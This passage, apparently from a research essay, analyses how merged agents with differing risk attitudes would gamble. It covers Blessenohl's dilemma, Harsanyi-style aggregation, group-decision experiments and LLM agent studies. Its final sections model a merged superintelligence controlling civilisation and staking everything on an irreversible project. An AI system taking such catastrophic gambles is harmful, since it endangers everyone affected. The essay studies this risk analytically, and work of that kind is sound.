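Suppose two patients have utilities proportional to years of life, but one has r(p) = p and the other r(p) = p². The first values the risky treatment at −1.8 and chooses it over a certain −2. The second values it at −18 + 0.81 × 18 = −3.42 and chooses the certain loss.

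An agent with linear utility and r(p) = p² values a coin toss for 100 units or nothing at 25 units, as the square-root agent does. If both start with no resources, they agree on every gamble that pays 100 or nothing, whatever the odds. But if each starts with 1,000 units, the square-root agent values the toss at about 49, while the other still values it at 25.

The agent with r(p) = p² also violates independence. It prefers a sure 30 to the toss, but its preference reverses when each option is mixed half and half with a sure 100. The first mixture pays 30 or 100 with equal chances, which the agent values at 30 + 0.25 × 70 = 47.5. The second pays 100 with a probability of 75% and otherwise nothing, which the agent values at 56.25.

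### Blessenohl's dilemma

In *Risk Attitudes and Social Choice* (2020), Simon Blessenohl found a problem for anyone who chooses on behalf of people with different attitudes to risk. As *Risk Attitudes and Justifiability to Each* (2022) summarises it, sometimes, for every available option, there is another that everybody prefers or that is sure to turn out better.

The following numbers illustrate the problem. Alice and Bob both have linear utility, but Alice has r(p) = p² and Bob is risk-neutral. The merged agent must choose between two plans whose results depend on a fair coin:

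| | Heads | Tails | Alice's valuation | Bob's valuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan X | Alice 100, Bob 40 | Alice 0, Bob 40 | 25 | 40 |
| Plan Y | Alice 30, Bob 100 | Alice 30, Bob 0 | 30 | 50 |

Both members prefer plan Y, which gives Alice the sure amount and Bob the gamble. But suppose the merged agent cares equally about a unit for Alice and a unit for Bob. Under either plan, one member gets the gamble, which gives 100 on heads and nothing on tails. The other gets a sure 40 under X but only 30 under Y. Plan X is therefore better by 10 units whichever way the coin lands.

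If the merged agent chooses Y, it violates statewise dominance, the principle that an option is at least as good as another if its outcome is at least as good in every state of the world. If it chooses X, it overrules both members. Unequal weights don't solve the problem, because if a unit for Alice counted twice as much as a unit for Bob, halving all her amounts would recreate it.

Alice and Bob agree about the probabilities and neither is misinformed, so the objections to spurious unanimity don't apply here.

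### Why a bending utility function avoids the dilemma

Suppose Alice maximises expected utility and has a square-root utility function. She still values her part of X at 25 and prefers Y. If both members' utilities run from 0 for nothing to 1 for 100 units, Harsanyi's equally weighted sum on heads is 1.40 for X and 1.55 for Y. On tails it is 0.40 for X and 0.55 for Y. The merged agent prefers Y whichever way the coin lands, so it agrees with its members. It avoids the dilemma because it values 30 units for Alice more than 40 for Bob.

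Cibinel (2024) warns in *Welfare and autonomy under risk* that restoring expected utility does not solve the problem for everyone. A moral observer who follows Sen in measuring welfare separately from choices among gambles may think 40 units of welfare for Bob are better than 30 for Alice. Members of a merger have less reason to worry, because they can agree on any ranking of outcomes that suits them all.

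But if Alice has linear utility and r(p) = p², no ranking that depends only on how much each member gets will work. She values a coin toss at 75% of its worse result plus 25% of its better one, so an extra unit matters three times as much to her in the worse outcome, while Bob values it equally in both. If the merged agent would take up to k units from Bob to give Alice one more, k must be exactly three times as high in the outcome where Alice gets less. Otherwise, the agent could shift resources towards Alice in one outcome and towards Bob in the other, at rates it considers neutral, and both members would prefer the result.

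Now let Alice's possible amounts be 10, 20 and 30. A toss between 10 and 20 requires k to be three times as high at 10 as at 20, and a toss between 20 and 30 requires it to be three times as high at 20 as at 30. It must therefore be nine times as high at 10 as at 30, but a toss between 10 and 30 requires it to be only three times as high.

Expected utility maximisers do not cause this contradiction. How much they value an extra unit in some outcome depends on that outcome and its probability, not on how the outcome ranks among the possible results.

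### Which principle should give way?

The merged agent could ignore its members' risk attitudes and apply a single one to everybody. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* describes a disagreement about which risk attitude to use when choosing for another person. Buchak thinks we must defer to that person's attitude, while Luc Bovens finds it reasonable to choose more conservatively for others than they would for themselves. But if the merged agent imposed risk neutrality on Alice and Bob, it would choose plan X, which both of them value less than Y, so they would have little reason to join the merger.

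The members could also let the agent choose Y and accept that the outcome will be worse by the agent's own ranking. But if the agent can still change plans after the toss, it would give up almost 10 units to switch to X whichever way the coin landed. Alice and Bob would end up with the plan they had both rejected, and would also have lost those units. To prevent this, the members would have to build an agent that keeps to Y, much as Garrabrant's couple keep to their original plan.

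If the members can transfer resources, they can do better by choosing plan X and giving Alice a fixed 35 units. Bob then gets 105 on heads and 5 on tails, which he values at 55. Both prefer this to Y, and the total is 10 units higher whatever happens. This fits Ghossoub and colleagues' finding that the boldest member should often bear all the risk. The dilemma is therefore most serious when members cannot compensate each other, for example because they care about different things and neither can use what the other gets.

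Cibinel considers letting the ranking of outcomes depend on members' risk attitudes. In his example, one policy tosses a coin to decide which of two people gets 10 units of welfare and which gets none, while a second policy gives both people 5 for certain. If both people are risk-seeking and prefer the first policy, then respecting their preferences and dominance requires (10, 0) to be better than (5, 5). If both are risk-averse and prefer the second, (5, 5) must be better. *A new puzzle in the social evaluation of risk* (2021) presents a related result that no criterion can be rational, respect individual preferences and exclude people's risk attitudes from the assessment of situations without risk.

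Cibinel objects that theories of this kind either neglect welfare or give some people's welfare priority because of their risk attitudes, even when there is no risk. Risk attitudes would be a strange basis for priority in medical triage, but they are less strange in a merger, where bargaining already makes each member's share depend on its attitude to risk. But as the calculation with three amounts shows, members like Alice also require the agent to count what could have happened as part of each outcome.

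*Risk Attitudes and Justifiability to Each* instead proposes resolving the dilemma by considering the complaints people could make about a choice. If Alice and Bob both prefer Y in advance, it is natural to think that neither can complain when the agent chooses it. But an agent that reasons this way still needs a way to keep to Y after the toss.

### What remains of Harsanyi's result?

McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2020), in *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility*, show that much of Harsanyi's conclusion survives if everyone's prospects can be ranked on one common scale. The merged agent must then use this common ranking to compare options, roughly as an individual would if they had an equal chance of ending up in each member's position. If the common ranking satisfies expected utility theory, the agent maximises expected total utility, but the theorem also holds if the ranking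 violates all of the theory's axioms.

When a gamble gives every member the same result, it offers the same prospect from each member's position, so the merged agent is exactly as cautious as its members. The merged agent is also still indifferent between a coin toss that decides whether both members win or neither does and one that decides which of them wins.

However, the merged agent may be bolder than its members about other gambles and overrule them. Suppose Alice and Bob both have linear utility and r(p) = p², and Bob will get 100 units whatever happens. Alice prefers a sure 30 to a coin toss for 100 or nothing. The merged agent evaluates her options as if it had an equal chance of being Alice or Bob, which turns them into the two mixtures that reversed a single agent's preference. It values Alice's sure 30 at 47.5 and her toss at 56.25, so it makes her take the toss. It would do the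 same even if the sure option gave Bob an extra unit, so that both members preferred it.

Violating independence causes this. *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* (2019) keeps independence but drops the conditions that no outcome is infinitely better or worse than another and that an agent can compare all its options. If the merged agent is indifferent whenever all its members are, it must still combine their values linearly, although a single number may no longer be enough to express each value.

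The members can also maximise expected utility while the merged agent does not. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) cites work by Yves Sprumont, who dropped the expected utility assumption for the group and arrived at a relative egalitarian rule. The rule scales each member's expected utility from 0 to 1 and gives priority to whoever has the least.

Such a rule can favour the less risk-averse member, even though it may sound cautious. Suppose one member has linear utility, the other has square-root utility, and the merged agent is offered a gamble that would either double everything it has or lose it all. If each member's utility is scaled from 0 at ruin to 1 at double, declining the gamble is worth 0.50 to the linear member and 0.71 to the square-root member, while accepting it is worth p, the chance of success, to both. The linear member has the lower utility without the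 gamble, so the merged agent accepts whenever p is above 50%.

### Members that have not made up their minds

An AI that weighs several moral theories, or whose training left its goals vague, may be unable to say whether it prefers a gamble or a sure thing. Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, represent such a member by a set of utility functions. The member considers one option at least as good as another only if every function in its set agrees, and it reserves judgement if the functions conflict.

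Suppose Bob has linear utility, while Alice can't decide between linear utility, square-root utility and mixtures of the two. Bob accepts the double-or-nothing gamble when its chance of success is above 50%. Alice refuses below 50%, accepts above 71% and is undecided in between.

Danan, Gajdos and Tallon extended Harsanyi's theorem to members of this kind in 2015. If the merged agent follows the ordinary Pareto rule, each of its utility functions must be a weighted sum that combines one function from each member's set. But the agent doesn't have to keep every such combination. It could keep only the one that uses Alice's linear utility function and gamble at a 51% chance of success, even though Alice herself is undecided.

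Kurata and Nakamura add another rule to prevent this. The merged agent must not consider one option at least as good as another if no member does, so it reserves judgement whenever every member does. They prove that, under this rule, the merged agent must include every combination of the members' functions, with some weights. The proof assumes that all these functions rank some pair of outcomes the same way.

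If each function is scaled to 1 at the members' present resources and the weights are equal, the merged agent of Alice and Bob refuses below 50%, accepts above 59%, and is undecided in between. Its undecided range is narrower than Alice's because Bob has a definite view.

A merged agent can also be undecided when none of its members is. For example, a linear and a square-root member might merge without settling their weights, leaving an agent that accepts only what every possible weighting supports. That agent is undecided when the chance of winning is between 50% and 71%.

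An undecided agent must still do something, so its default determines how much risk it takes. If it leaves things as they are whenever it reserves judgement, it takes the gamble only when the chance of winning is above 71%, as its most cautious member would. But if the gamble is already under way and stopping it requires action, the same agent lets it continue whenever the chance is above 50%, as its boldest member would.

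### An investor bolder than the two it combines

*Equilibrium Investment with Random Risk Aversion* (Cheng, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studies an investor who is unsure of their relative risk aversion. The investor calculates the certainty equivalent of an investment plan for each possible level of risk aversion, then averages them by probability. An investor who judges plans by this average may later want to abandon an earlier plan, so Cheng and colleagues look for strategies that the investor will never want to depart from.

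In one example, the first investor's relative risk aversion has a 20% chance of being 0.1 and an 80% chance of being 8. The second investor's is 1.5 with certainty. Cheng and colleagues average the two investors' values to form a combined investor, whose risk aversion has a 20% chance of being 0.8 and an 80% chance of being 4.75. Fifty years before the final date, the combined investor takes more risk than either original investor.

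At every moment, each investor behaves as if their risk aversion were a single number, which changes with the time remaining. These values follow from the formula that Cheng and colleagues derive (own arithmetic):

| Years remaining | First investor | Second investor | Combined investor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 6.4 | 1.5 | 4.0 |
| 30 | 5.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 50 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 60 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.8 |

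The combined investor is the boldest only when about 47 to 53 years remain. With more time remaining, the first investor is bolder.

The effective risk aversion is a weighted average of the possible levels. The weight on each level R is proportional to its probability times exp(−Rv/2), where v is the total variance the investor still expects to take on. When many risky years lie ahead, the plan's certainty equivalent is close to zero at high levels of risk aversion. More risk can hardly reduce it, so those levels barely affect the average. The combined investor reaches this point sooner than the first investor because it takes more risk in later years, and its lower possible level of 0.8 is below the second investor's 1.5.

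This doesn't contradict the finding that a merged agent's attitude to an indivisible gamble is an average of its members' attitudes, because that finding applies to a weighted sum of utilities. Cheng and colleagues instead average risk-aversion coefficients and then certainty equivalents. The combined investor's possible risk-aversion levels are 0.8 and 4.75, neither of which either original investor considered possible. The model also describes a single uncertain person, so treating it as a merger is only an analogy.

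Averaging coefficients can also make the combined investor more cautious than either investor alone. Cheng and colleagues prove that this always happens if the two uncertain investors have independent risk aversions with the same distribution and taking risk earns a return.

Their other examples include an investor who is probably as cautious as another, and may be more cautious, yet takes more risk when the investment horizon is long. Ordinary sums of utilities can behave similarly. Two CARA members with risk-aversion coefficients of 0.01 and 0.02 and equal weights form an agent with a coefficient of 0.0142 when it has 100 units. Raising the second member's coefficient to 0.05 lowers the agent's to 0.0134, because the more cautious member then has less to gain from additional resources.

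Suppose a group must respect unanimous preferences and become more risk-averse when its members do. Hayashi (2020) shows in *Can we have a sensible definition of collective risk aversion?* that, for any given way the members rank sure outcomes, one individual's risk preference must then always decide for the group.

### Would coherence lead to expected utility?

Many writers on AI expect capable agents to become expected utility maximisers, because an agent that violates expected utility theory can choose something that is sure to be worse for it. This argument is fairly strong if the members already maximise expected utility and share their beliefs. Cibinel cites a result by Fleurbaey that replaces Harsanyi's premise about the merged agent with statewise dominance. Together with the ex ante Pareto rule and some weak assumptions, dominance implies that the merged agent maximises a sum of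 the members' utilities. A merged agent that maximises the product of expected utilities violates dominance, because it can rank a coin toss above both of its possible results.

If members do not maximise expected utility, the same two principles may be impossible to satisfy together. A merged agent that follows the ex ante Pareto rule has to rank gambles that affect only Alice as she does, so if she violates independence, it will too. Alice would then face pressure to maximise expected utility before the merger. The other members might refuse to join unless she did, or she might change voluntarily to get a better deal.

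Incomplete preferences are easier to keep. An agent that has them can avoid sure losses by remembering the options it has turned down and never accepting anything worse. The members therefore don't have to settle their weights for the whole to be coherent in this sense.

Alice would also lose something by switching to expected utility. She values a fair coin toss for any prize at a quarter of the prize, however rich she is, so no utility function matches all her choices. Square-root utility would match her choices about gambles that pay 100 or nothing, but only until she acquired other resources.

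## What do experiments on groups show?

For decades, psychologists and economists have compared the choices of real groups with those of their members, usually the average member. In the sense used so far, a merged agent is bolder than its members only if it takes a gamble that all of them would refuse. A group in these experiments can therefore "shift" towards risk and still stay well within the range of its members' choices.

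### The risky shift

The research began with Stoner's (1961) master's thesis at MIT, *A comparison of individual and group decisions involving risk*. Participants read stories about people facing a risky choice, such as an engineer who could leave a secure job for a new company that might fail. They gave the lowest chance of success at which they would advise taking the risk, then discussed the story in a group and agreed on an answer. The groups tended to accept lower chances of success than their members had on average before the discussion.

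Psychologists called this the risky shift and proposed competing explanations for it throughout the 1960s. A teaching exercise from the University of Sussex describes a popular one, that each member feels less responsible for a group's decision because nobody could blame a single person if it went badly. This would not make a merged agent more willing to take risks, since it decides alone.

In later experiments, groups became more cautious about some dilemmas. Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni then showed in 1969 that the effect extended beyond risk. French students discussed Charles de Gaulle, whom they already liked, and Americans, whom they tended to view critically, and both attitudes grew stronger. Discussion moves a group further in the direction its members already lean, which psychologists now call group polarisation. On this account, Stoner's groups became bolder because most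 of his dilemmas made people lean towards taking the risk.

Psychologists have suggested that groups polarise because members hear more persuasive arguments for one side, or because they want to appear closer to what they see as the group's ideal. Neither process can affect an agent that maximises a weighted sum of fixed utility functions. Polarisation could matter earlier, while the members are still discussing what to build, or in a coalition like Ngo's, whose parts keep bargaining.

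### Lotteries for real money

Stoner's participants gave advice about imaginary people and had no stake in the outcome. Economists later repeated the comparison with real money. Shupp and Williams (2006), in *Risk Preference Differentials of Small Groups and Individuals*, asked people how much they would pay to play nine lotteries, with chances of winning from 10% to 90%. An individual could win $20, and a group of three could win $60. Each group discussed its bid and had to agree on it unanimously. An early version of the paper covers 52 individuals and 16 groups.

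Baker, Laury and Williams (2008), in *Comparing Small‐Group and Individual Behavior in Lottery‐Choice Experiments*, gave people ten choices between a safe lottery, whose two prizes are similar, and a risky one, whose prizes are far apart. The chance of the higher prize rises by 10 percentage points from one choice to the next. The more often someone picks the safe lottery, the more risk-averse they seem. Their groups of three talked until they agreed.

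In *Group and individual risk preferences* (2004), Masclet, Loheac and colleagues used a similar menu, but group members were anonymous and voted until they were unanimous. Baker and colleagues describe a 2005 experiment by Glenn Harrison and colleagues in which anonymous groups of three decided by majority vote without talking.

| Experiment | How groups decided | Groups compared with individuals |
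|---|---|---|
| Shupp and Williams | Discussion, unanimity | More cautious at odds of 40% or less, similar at 50–70%, slightly bolder at 80% or more |
| Baker and colleagues | Discussion, unanimity | No significant difference in the total number of safe choices, but closer to risk-neutral choices at 10–30% and 80–100% |
| Masclet and colleagues | Repeated anonymous votes, unanimity | More safe choices at low odds |
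| Harrison and colleagues | One anonymous vote, majority | No difference found |

In several of these experiments, groups chose more safely than individuals when the odds were poor, but this doesn't necessarily mean that groups are more risk-averse. On Baker's menu, even a risk-neutral person picks the safe lottery when the chance of the higher prize is 40% or less, so groups that pick it more often at 10–30% may simply be making fewer mistakes. Fewer mistakes can't explain the result in Shupp and Williams, where groups bid well below the average winnings at low odds and so moved away from risk neutrality.

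Some of the disagreement comes from how studies compare groups with individuals. When Baker and colleagues had the same people choose first alone and then in groups, the groups made significantly more safe choices than their members had on average. Shupp and Williams also had people bid alone and then together in a follow-up. Groups were again more cautious in the four riskiest lotteries, but they were not significantly bolder at good odds, where they had been slightly bolder before.

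The voting rule may matter too. Morone, Nuzzo and Temerario note in *Decision process and preferences over risk under the "endogenous decision rule"* (2021) that studies using majority rule found no appreciable difference between groups and individuals, while some that required unanimity found groups less risk-averse. But Masclet and colleagues required unanimity and found groups more risk-averse, so the voting rule can't fully explain the different results.

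Polarisation predicts the results poorly. At odds of 80% or more, the average individual was mildly cautious, while the average group bid slightly more and was close to risk-neutral. If discussion had strengthened the individuals' caution, as polarisation predicts, groups would have bid less than individuals.

Each member in these experiments faces the same prospect in the group as alone. When three people share a $60 lottery equally, for example, each has the same stakes as one person with a $20 lottery. The experiments therefore do not test whether sharing gains and losses makes groups bolder. The lotteries are more like indivisible gambles, where a merged agent maximizing an agreed sum of its members' utilities would have a risk attitude within the range of theirs.

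### Who gives way?

In the experiment by Masclet and colleagues, less risk-averse members were more likely to change their votes to match the group. Under Nash's rule, by contrast, when two members divide a sure amount, the more cautious one concedes more. One possible reason for the difference, suggested by Roth and Rothblum's work, is that a cautious member may insist on better terms when the agreement itself is risky. A simpler explanation is conformity. Most people in these experiments are fairly cautious, so a bold member is more likely to be in the minority and feel pressure to join the others.

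Masclet and colleagues also let some people choose whether to decide alone or in a group. Those who liked risk more were more willing to decide alone. This fits the earlier suggestion that cautious AIs might merge first while bold ones stay separate. However, people might also choose to decide alone because they dislike waiting for two strangers to agree.

*Group and individual risk preferences* (Masclet, Colombier and colleagues, 2009) reports that groups again chose safe lotteries more often than individuals when the team repeated the comparison with salaried and self-employed workers. The extra caution is therefore not limited to students.

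### Voting is different from adding utilities

In *How individual preferences are aggregated in groups*, Ambrus, Greiner and Pathak put 130 students into groups of five. Before each discussion, every student privately recorded what they wanted the group to do, knowing that this might be carried out instead of the group's decision. The groups then talked freely and could decide however they liked. The students changed groups twice, which produced 78 group decisions.

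Each decision covered ten choices between a safe lottery paying $6.00 or $4.80 and a risky one paying $11.50 or $0.30. A risk-neutral agent would pick the safe lottery five times, and an agent with square-root utility and no other resources would pick it seven times. Individuals picked it 6.31 times on average and groups 6.41 times. The difference is statistically significant but tiny, equivalent to groups needing about a one-percentage-point higher chance of the larger prize before taking the risk.

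The groups' choices were close to those of their median member, the one in the middle when members are ranked by caution, who picked the safe lottery 6.44 times on average. Ambrus and colleagues found no additional shift from being in a group. They think the groups looked cautious mainly because the median member was more cautious than the members' average. In other experiments the median member may be bolder than the average, which could explain why some researchers found risky shifts and others cautious ones.

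The linear and square-root members from earlier, who require a 50% and a 71% chance of success in a double-or-nothing gamble, show how this works. The table gives the chance that three of them would require together, first if they vote and then if they add their utilities with equal weights, each scaled to 1 at their present resources (own arithmetic):

| Members | Average of what they require alone | Majority vote | Sum of utilities |
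|---|---|---|---|
| One linear, two square-root | 64% | 71% | 62% |
| Two linear, one square-root | 57% | 50% | 55% |

Voting produces a cautious shift in the first row and a risky shift in the second, although nobody's attitude to risk has changed. A merged agent that added up the utilities would shift slightly towards risk in both cases.

In Ambrus's experiment, the most cautious member and the second boldest influenced the group's decision as well as the median member, but those two members' effects roughly cancelled out. Groups also varied less than individuals because they tended to moderate extreme views. Shupp and Williams likewise found less variation among groups than among individuals in seven of their nine lotteries.

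This moderation may not carry over to a designed merger. A majority vote counts members equally however much they stand to gain, but in a sum of utilities, a member with linear utility and enough to gain can outweigh everyone else. A committee with one reckless member may therefore avoid an enormous gamble that a merged agent with the same members would take. Laboratory prizes of $11.50 are too small to reveal this problem.

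### Members who change their minds

Discussion can also change what members want. In Ambrus's experiment, when a group's choice differed from a member's own, that member's next private choice moved about 39% of the way towards the group's. This happened even though the member had already joined a new group. Members with extreme views moved most, so discussion brought people closer together instead of polarising them.

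Viscusi, Phillips and Kroll (2011), in *Risky Investment Decisions*, found that seeing what others chose was enough to change people's investments, even when they didn't have to reach a joint decision. A merged agent with fixed utility functions has no equivalent of this influence. AIs that talked for a long time before merging might influence one another, and their original goals would then be a poor guide to the merged agent's behaviour.

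Ambrus and colleagues also provide a small test of Hosoya's claim that people act more carefully for a society than for themselves. In their last session, 15 students made some choices for the whole group and others only for themselves. On average, they picked the safe lottery 6.29 times for the group and 6.56 times for themselves. This result doesn't support Hosoya's claim, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

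Groups do not reliably maximise expected utility either. *Group decision rules and group rationality under risk* (2016) tested groups on two kinds of problem. In one, an option was clearly better than another, and discussion helped groups notice it. The other was the Allais paradox, a set of choices in which many people violate the independence axiom. Discussion had no effect there, and groups violated expected utility theory as often as individuals did. Discussion seems to help people find an answer they can all recognise as correct, but most people do not see following the independence axiom as clearly correct. If the members of a merger wanted the merged AI to satisfy the axiom, they would have to design it to do so.

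### Do people prefer to add or multiply?

In group lotteries, the members must reach a compromise themselves. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, instead asked people to judge compromises on behalf of others. The study tested whether people prefer the option with the largest sum of benefits or the one with the largest Nash product.

Each participant imagined that a health department was considering three proposals affecting three equally large groups. In one example, a proposal would cut the cost of a medical visit by $1 for one group and $101 for each of the others. Another would cut it by $51 for everyone. The unequal proposal has the larger sum of savings, $203 compared with $153, but the equal one has the larger product, because 51 × 51 × 51 is about 13 times 1 × 101 × 101. The third proposal was worse by both rules.

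Other scenarios concerned waiting times, travel times and years of life. Some participants also saw charts in which either an area represented the sum or a volume represented the product. There were 102 participants in each condition. When the rules disagreed, their answers were as follows:

| Charts shown | Chose the largest product | Chose the largest sum |
|---|---|---|
| Area | 76% | 12% |
| Volume | 67% | 18% |
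| Both | 73% | 11% |
| None | 54% | 17% |

People favoured the product most strongly when they saw the chart designed to represent the sum, so the charts do not seem to have created this preference. But the scenarios were hard to follow without charts. When both rules recommended the same proposal, only 42% of people who saw no chart picked it, compared with about three quarters of those who saw both charts.

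Moore and colleagues conclude that people's intuitions about compromise are contractualist, meaning that they look for something everyone could agree to. But the results are also consistent with utilitarianism, because the sum in these scenarios adds up dollars, days or years, while Harsanyi's adds up utilities. If each person's utility were the square root of the money they save, the equal proposal in the example would also have the larger sum of utilities, 21.4 against 21.1. A utilitarian who thinks the first $50 matters more than the next $50 can therefore choose the equal proposal. Moore and colleagues point out that maximising the product is the same as maximising a sum of logarithms.

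The study also provides little evidence about risk, because every proposal had a guaranteed outcome, and the versions of the product rule differ only on gambles.

The choice between a sum and a product may matter less often than these results suggest. Moore and colleagues deliberately picked scenarios in which the rules disagreed. In three existing datasets of moral judgements and dilemmas, the rules disagreed in only about 0.7% to 1.5% of cases.

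They put the same questions to large language models, with written instructions in place of the charts. When the rules disagreed, GPT-4, a model from 2023, favoured the product even more strongly than people did. But when both rules pointed to the same proposal in the same type of scenario, it beat chance only if the prompt explained how to calculate the product but not the sum. It may have been looking for equal outcomes or following some other shortcut. Claude 3 behaved similarly, and smaller models performed closer to chance.

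### Language models that take risks together

*Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026) measured how pairs of language-model agents take risks. It compared 800 agents, all running Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, with 764 people who had done the same task.

Each agent looked for food at one of nine locations. Higher-numbered locations had more food but a greater risk of predator attack, which the agent had to learn from experience. After 120 rounds alone, agents played 60 rounds in pairs. Each member chose a location, and the pair went to the midpoint. The researchers doubled the gains and losses and divided them equally, so each agent's stakes were the same as when it played alone.

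The researchers gave each agent a cautious, neutral or bold personality through its instructions. Alone, these agents chose average locations of 3.1, 4.5 and 7.2. Their choices in pairs were as follows (the middle column is own arithmetic from those averages):

| Pair | Average of the two types' solo choices | Average choice in the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Bold and bold | 7.2 | 6.9 |
| Bold and neutral | 5.8 | 5.8 |
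| Bold and cautious | 5.1 | 5.7 |
| Neutral and cautious | 3.8 | 4.1 |

Mixed pairs' choices stayed between those their members made alone, but pairs with a cautious member moved about a third to half a step towards risk. Cautious agents changed their choices more than bold ones did. Among people, bold members changed more, which fits the finding by Masclet and colleagues that bold members give way.

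The agents may have been following rewards more than compromising. Cautious agents on their own earned 7.7 points per round, while agents in bold-cautious pairs earned about 15.9 each, so moving forward earned more points. People moved further when their partner was further away, and they responded when the partner moved towards them. The agents reacted only weakly to the distance and showed no detectable response to their partner's moves.

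Because the rules sent each pair to the midpoint, the study can't show where two AIs would end up if they negotiated the rule themselves. A short personality description in the instructions moved an agent by up to four steps, while a partner typically moved it much less. A merged AI's attitude to risk could therefore depend more on how someone worded its instructions than on how it weighed its members.

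Language-model agents may not polarise as people do. In *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026), groups of agents discussed their opinions under 24 set-ups. On average, their agreed position was only 0.09 points closer to the negative end of the scale than their initial ratings. When their opinions were furthest apart, they moved 0.58 points towards the centre. The agents discussed opinions rather than gambles, so the result is only indirect evidence about risk.

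*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) put agents in a collective-risk dilemma, where group members decide how much to contribute to avoid a possible shared loss. The agents contributed almost the same amount whatever the risk. When the instructions said that only an agent's own payoff mattered, just one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, contributed little at low risk and its fair share at high risk. The experiment measures cooperation more than caution, but an agent whose choices hardly depend on the odds may not have a consistent attitude to risk that a merger could preserve.

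None of these experiments combined conflicting preferences in a single model and then measured how it gambled. Researchers could train one model on the choices of a cautious agent and another on those of a bold agent, train a third on both, and offer all three the same gambles. If all three estimated the odds alike and the third accepted gambles that both of the others refused, it would not be maximising a weighted sum of their utilities.

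## Would a merged superintelligence stake everything on one gamble?

Experimenters can offer groups only small stakes, but a merged superintelligence in control of civilisation might have to decide whether to start an irreversible project, such as a physics experiment that could open up vast new resources or destroy everything. Its decision would depend partly on its members' goals and partly on how they had combined those goals.

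Take two members with one unit of resources each. The linear member values every unit equally. The satisfied member wants one unit, already has it, and has no use for more. The project has a 90% chance of multiplying both holdings by ten and a 10% chance of destroying everything. The members' expected utilities are as follows (own arithmetic, as are the variations below):

| | Linear member | Satisfied member |
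|---|---|---|
| Leave things as they are | 1 | 1 |
| Go ahead with the project | 9 | 0.9 |

### Fixed weights against a veto

Acting alone, the linear member would go ahead at any chance of success above 10%, and the satisfied member would never go ahead. Suppose the chance is 90% and a merged agent adds up their utilities with fixed weights. It goes ahead if the linear member has more than 1/81 of the total weight, because that member's expected gain is 8 and the other's expected loss is only 0.1. If the project could multiply holdings by a thousand instead of ten, a share of about 1/9,000 would be enough.

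The members could easily end up with equal weights, since Nash's rule assigns these if both would get nothing without a deal. The merged agent then accepts any chance of success above 18%, so it would go ahead even if the project were four times as likely to destroy everything as to succeed.

After one success, the merged AI would stake everything again. The linear member would then hold ten units and would need only 1/801 of the weight to make the AI take the next gamble. If similar projects kept coming up, the chance that anything was left would be 35% after ten projects and 0.5% after fifty.

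Suppose the merged agent bargains at every decision and uses the status quo as the disagreement point. Any member can then veto a change. The satisfied member can only lose from the project, and nobody can compensate it because extra resources are worth nothing to it. The agent therefore refuses the project whether the chance of success is 90% or 99.9999%.

Refusing isn't always the safe option, however. Suppose some other danger has a 12% chance of destroying everything, and a successful project would remove it. The satisfied member would then prefer the project, because it raises the chance of survival from 88% to 90%. If such a member holds a veto, it pushes the merged agent towards whatever makes ruin least likely, which may be a drastic step.

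The veto also weakens if the satisfied member values further units even slightly. Suppose each further unit is worth a thousandth of the first to that member. It would then accept the 10% risk in return for about 112 units if the project succeeded. The linear member couldn't offer that many if the project increased resources tenfold, to 20 units in total, but it could if the increase were a hundredfold, to 200.

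Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on whether trade between value systems could lead to a very good future, suggests that people may become much harder to satisfy as they get richer. If they bargained today under Nash's rule, some might get most of what they want from goods whose additional units quickly become less valuable to them. Once very rich, the same people may value any further gains linearly. A member that looks satisfied when it joins the merger may therefore not stay satisfied.

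### A small weight secures a share but not safety

Goals that need few resources make merging attractive. Forethought gives the example of a majority with common-sense values and a minority of total utilitarians, who want as much wellbeing as possible. If the majority gets the Milky Way and the minority gets all the other galaxies within reach, both come very close to the best future they can imagine. Two groups whose goals are linear in resources have much less to gain from each other. To gain more, they would need what Forethought calls a "hybrid good", which serves both goals with the same resources, such as a society of beings who are both blissful and wise.

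In *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*, Bostrom (2014) used the same feature of some goals to argue for mixing several of them in one AI. If human values need few resources and a superintelligence has an astronomical amount, giving human values some weight may matter more than excluding other values. In his example, a paperclip maximiser controls 100 billion galaxies, and its designers have also given it a modest interest in a second, bounded goal. Bostrom calculates that the AI would give up a billion galaxies to advance the second goal by one percentage point. His formula actually gives 100 million, which is still a lot for a goal with so little influence.

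The same small weight does almost nothing to prevent a gamble. Suppose a merged agent controls 10 billion galaxies, the project could raise this to 100 billion, and the satisfied member needs just one. Each member's utility runs from 0 for no galaxies to 1 for 100 billion. The agent will give the satisfied member its galaxy if that member has more than about one part in 100 billion of the weight. The member would need more than 89% of the weight to stop the project.

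Bostrom's own formula gives no protection here. It multiplies the main utility by one plus a small multiple of the satisfied member's bounded utility. If the main utility is linear, the bounded utility multiplies the values of the status quo and of success by the same factor, while ruin is worth 0 with or without it. The resulting agent therefore accepts any chance of success above 10%, just as the linear member would alone.

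### Keeping one share out of the gamble

The conflict disappears if the linear member can stake only its own unit, because it then expects 9 and the satisfied member keeps its 1. This might work for an attempt to settle distant galaxies, since failure would leave the Milky Way as it was, but not for a physics experiment that could destroy everything.

But a merged agent with fixed weights has no reason to respect the boundary. If it stakes both units and wins, it will have 20, and the satisfied member needs only one. Staking both gives the linear member an expected 17.1 units and the satisfied member 0.9. With equal weights this scores 18, compared with 10 if the agent stakes only the linear member's unit. Members who want to protect a share must write ownership into the agent's design or keep that share out of the merger.

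In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) thinks the easiest time to divide the universe among competing factions is before anyone sends out self-replicating probes. The factions could take separate regions or spread one agreed compromise everywhere. Separate regions would limit the damage from one faction's gamble, but they would also make it hard for factions to check on one another. Tomasik calculates that a signal from the edge of the Virgo Supercluster would take 55 million years to reach the centre. He suggests putting a balance of factions in every galaxy so that they can restrain one another locally, but this gives up much of the protection that distance provides.

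Risk-loving agents would rather gamble than divide resources. Tomasik gives the example of an agent that values a happy brain by the square of its size, though he thinks such agents are rare. If such an agent replaced the linear member, it would want to go ahead with the project at any chance of success above 1%.

### Selling the veto before it is worth anything

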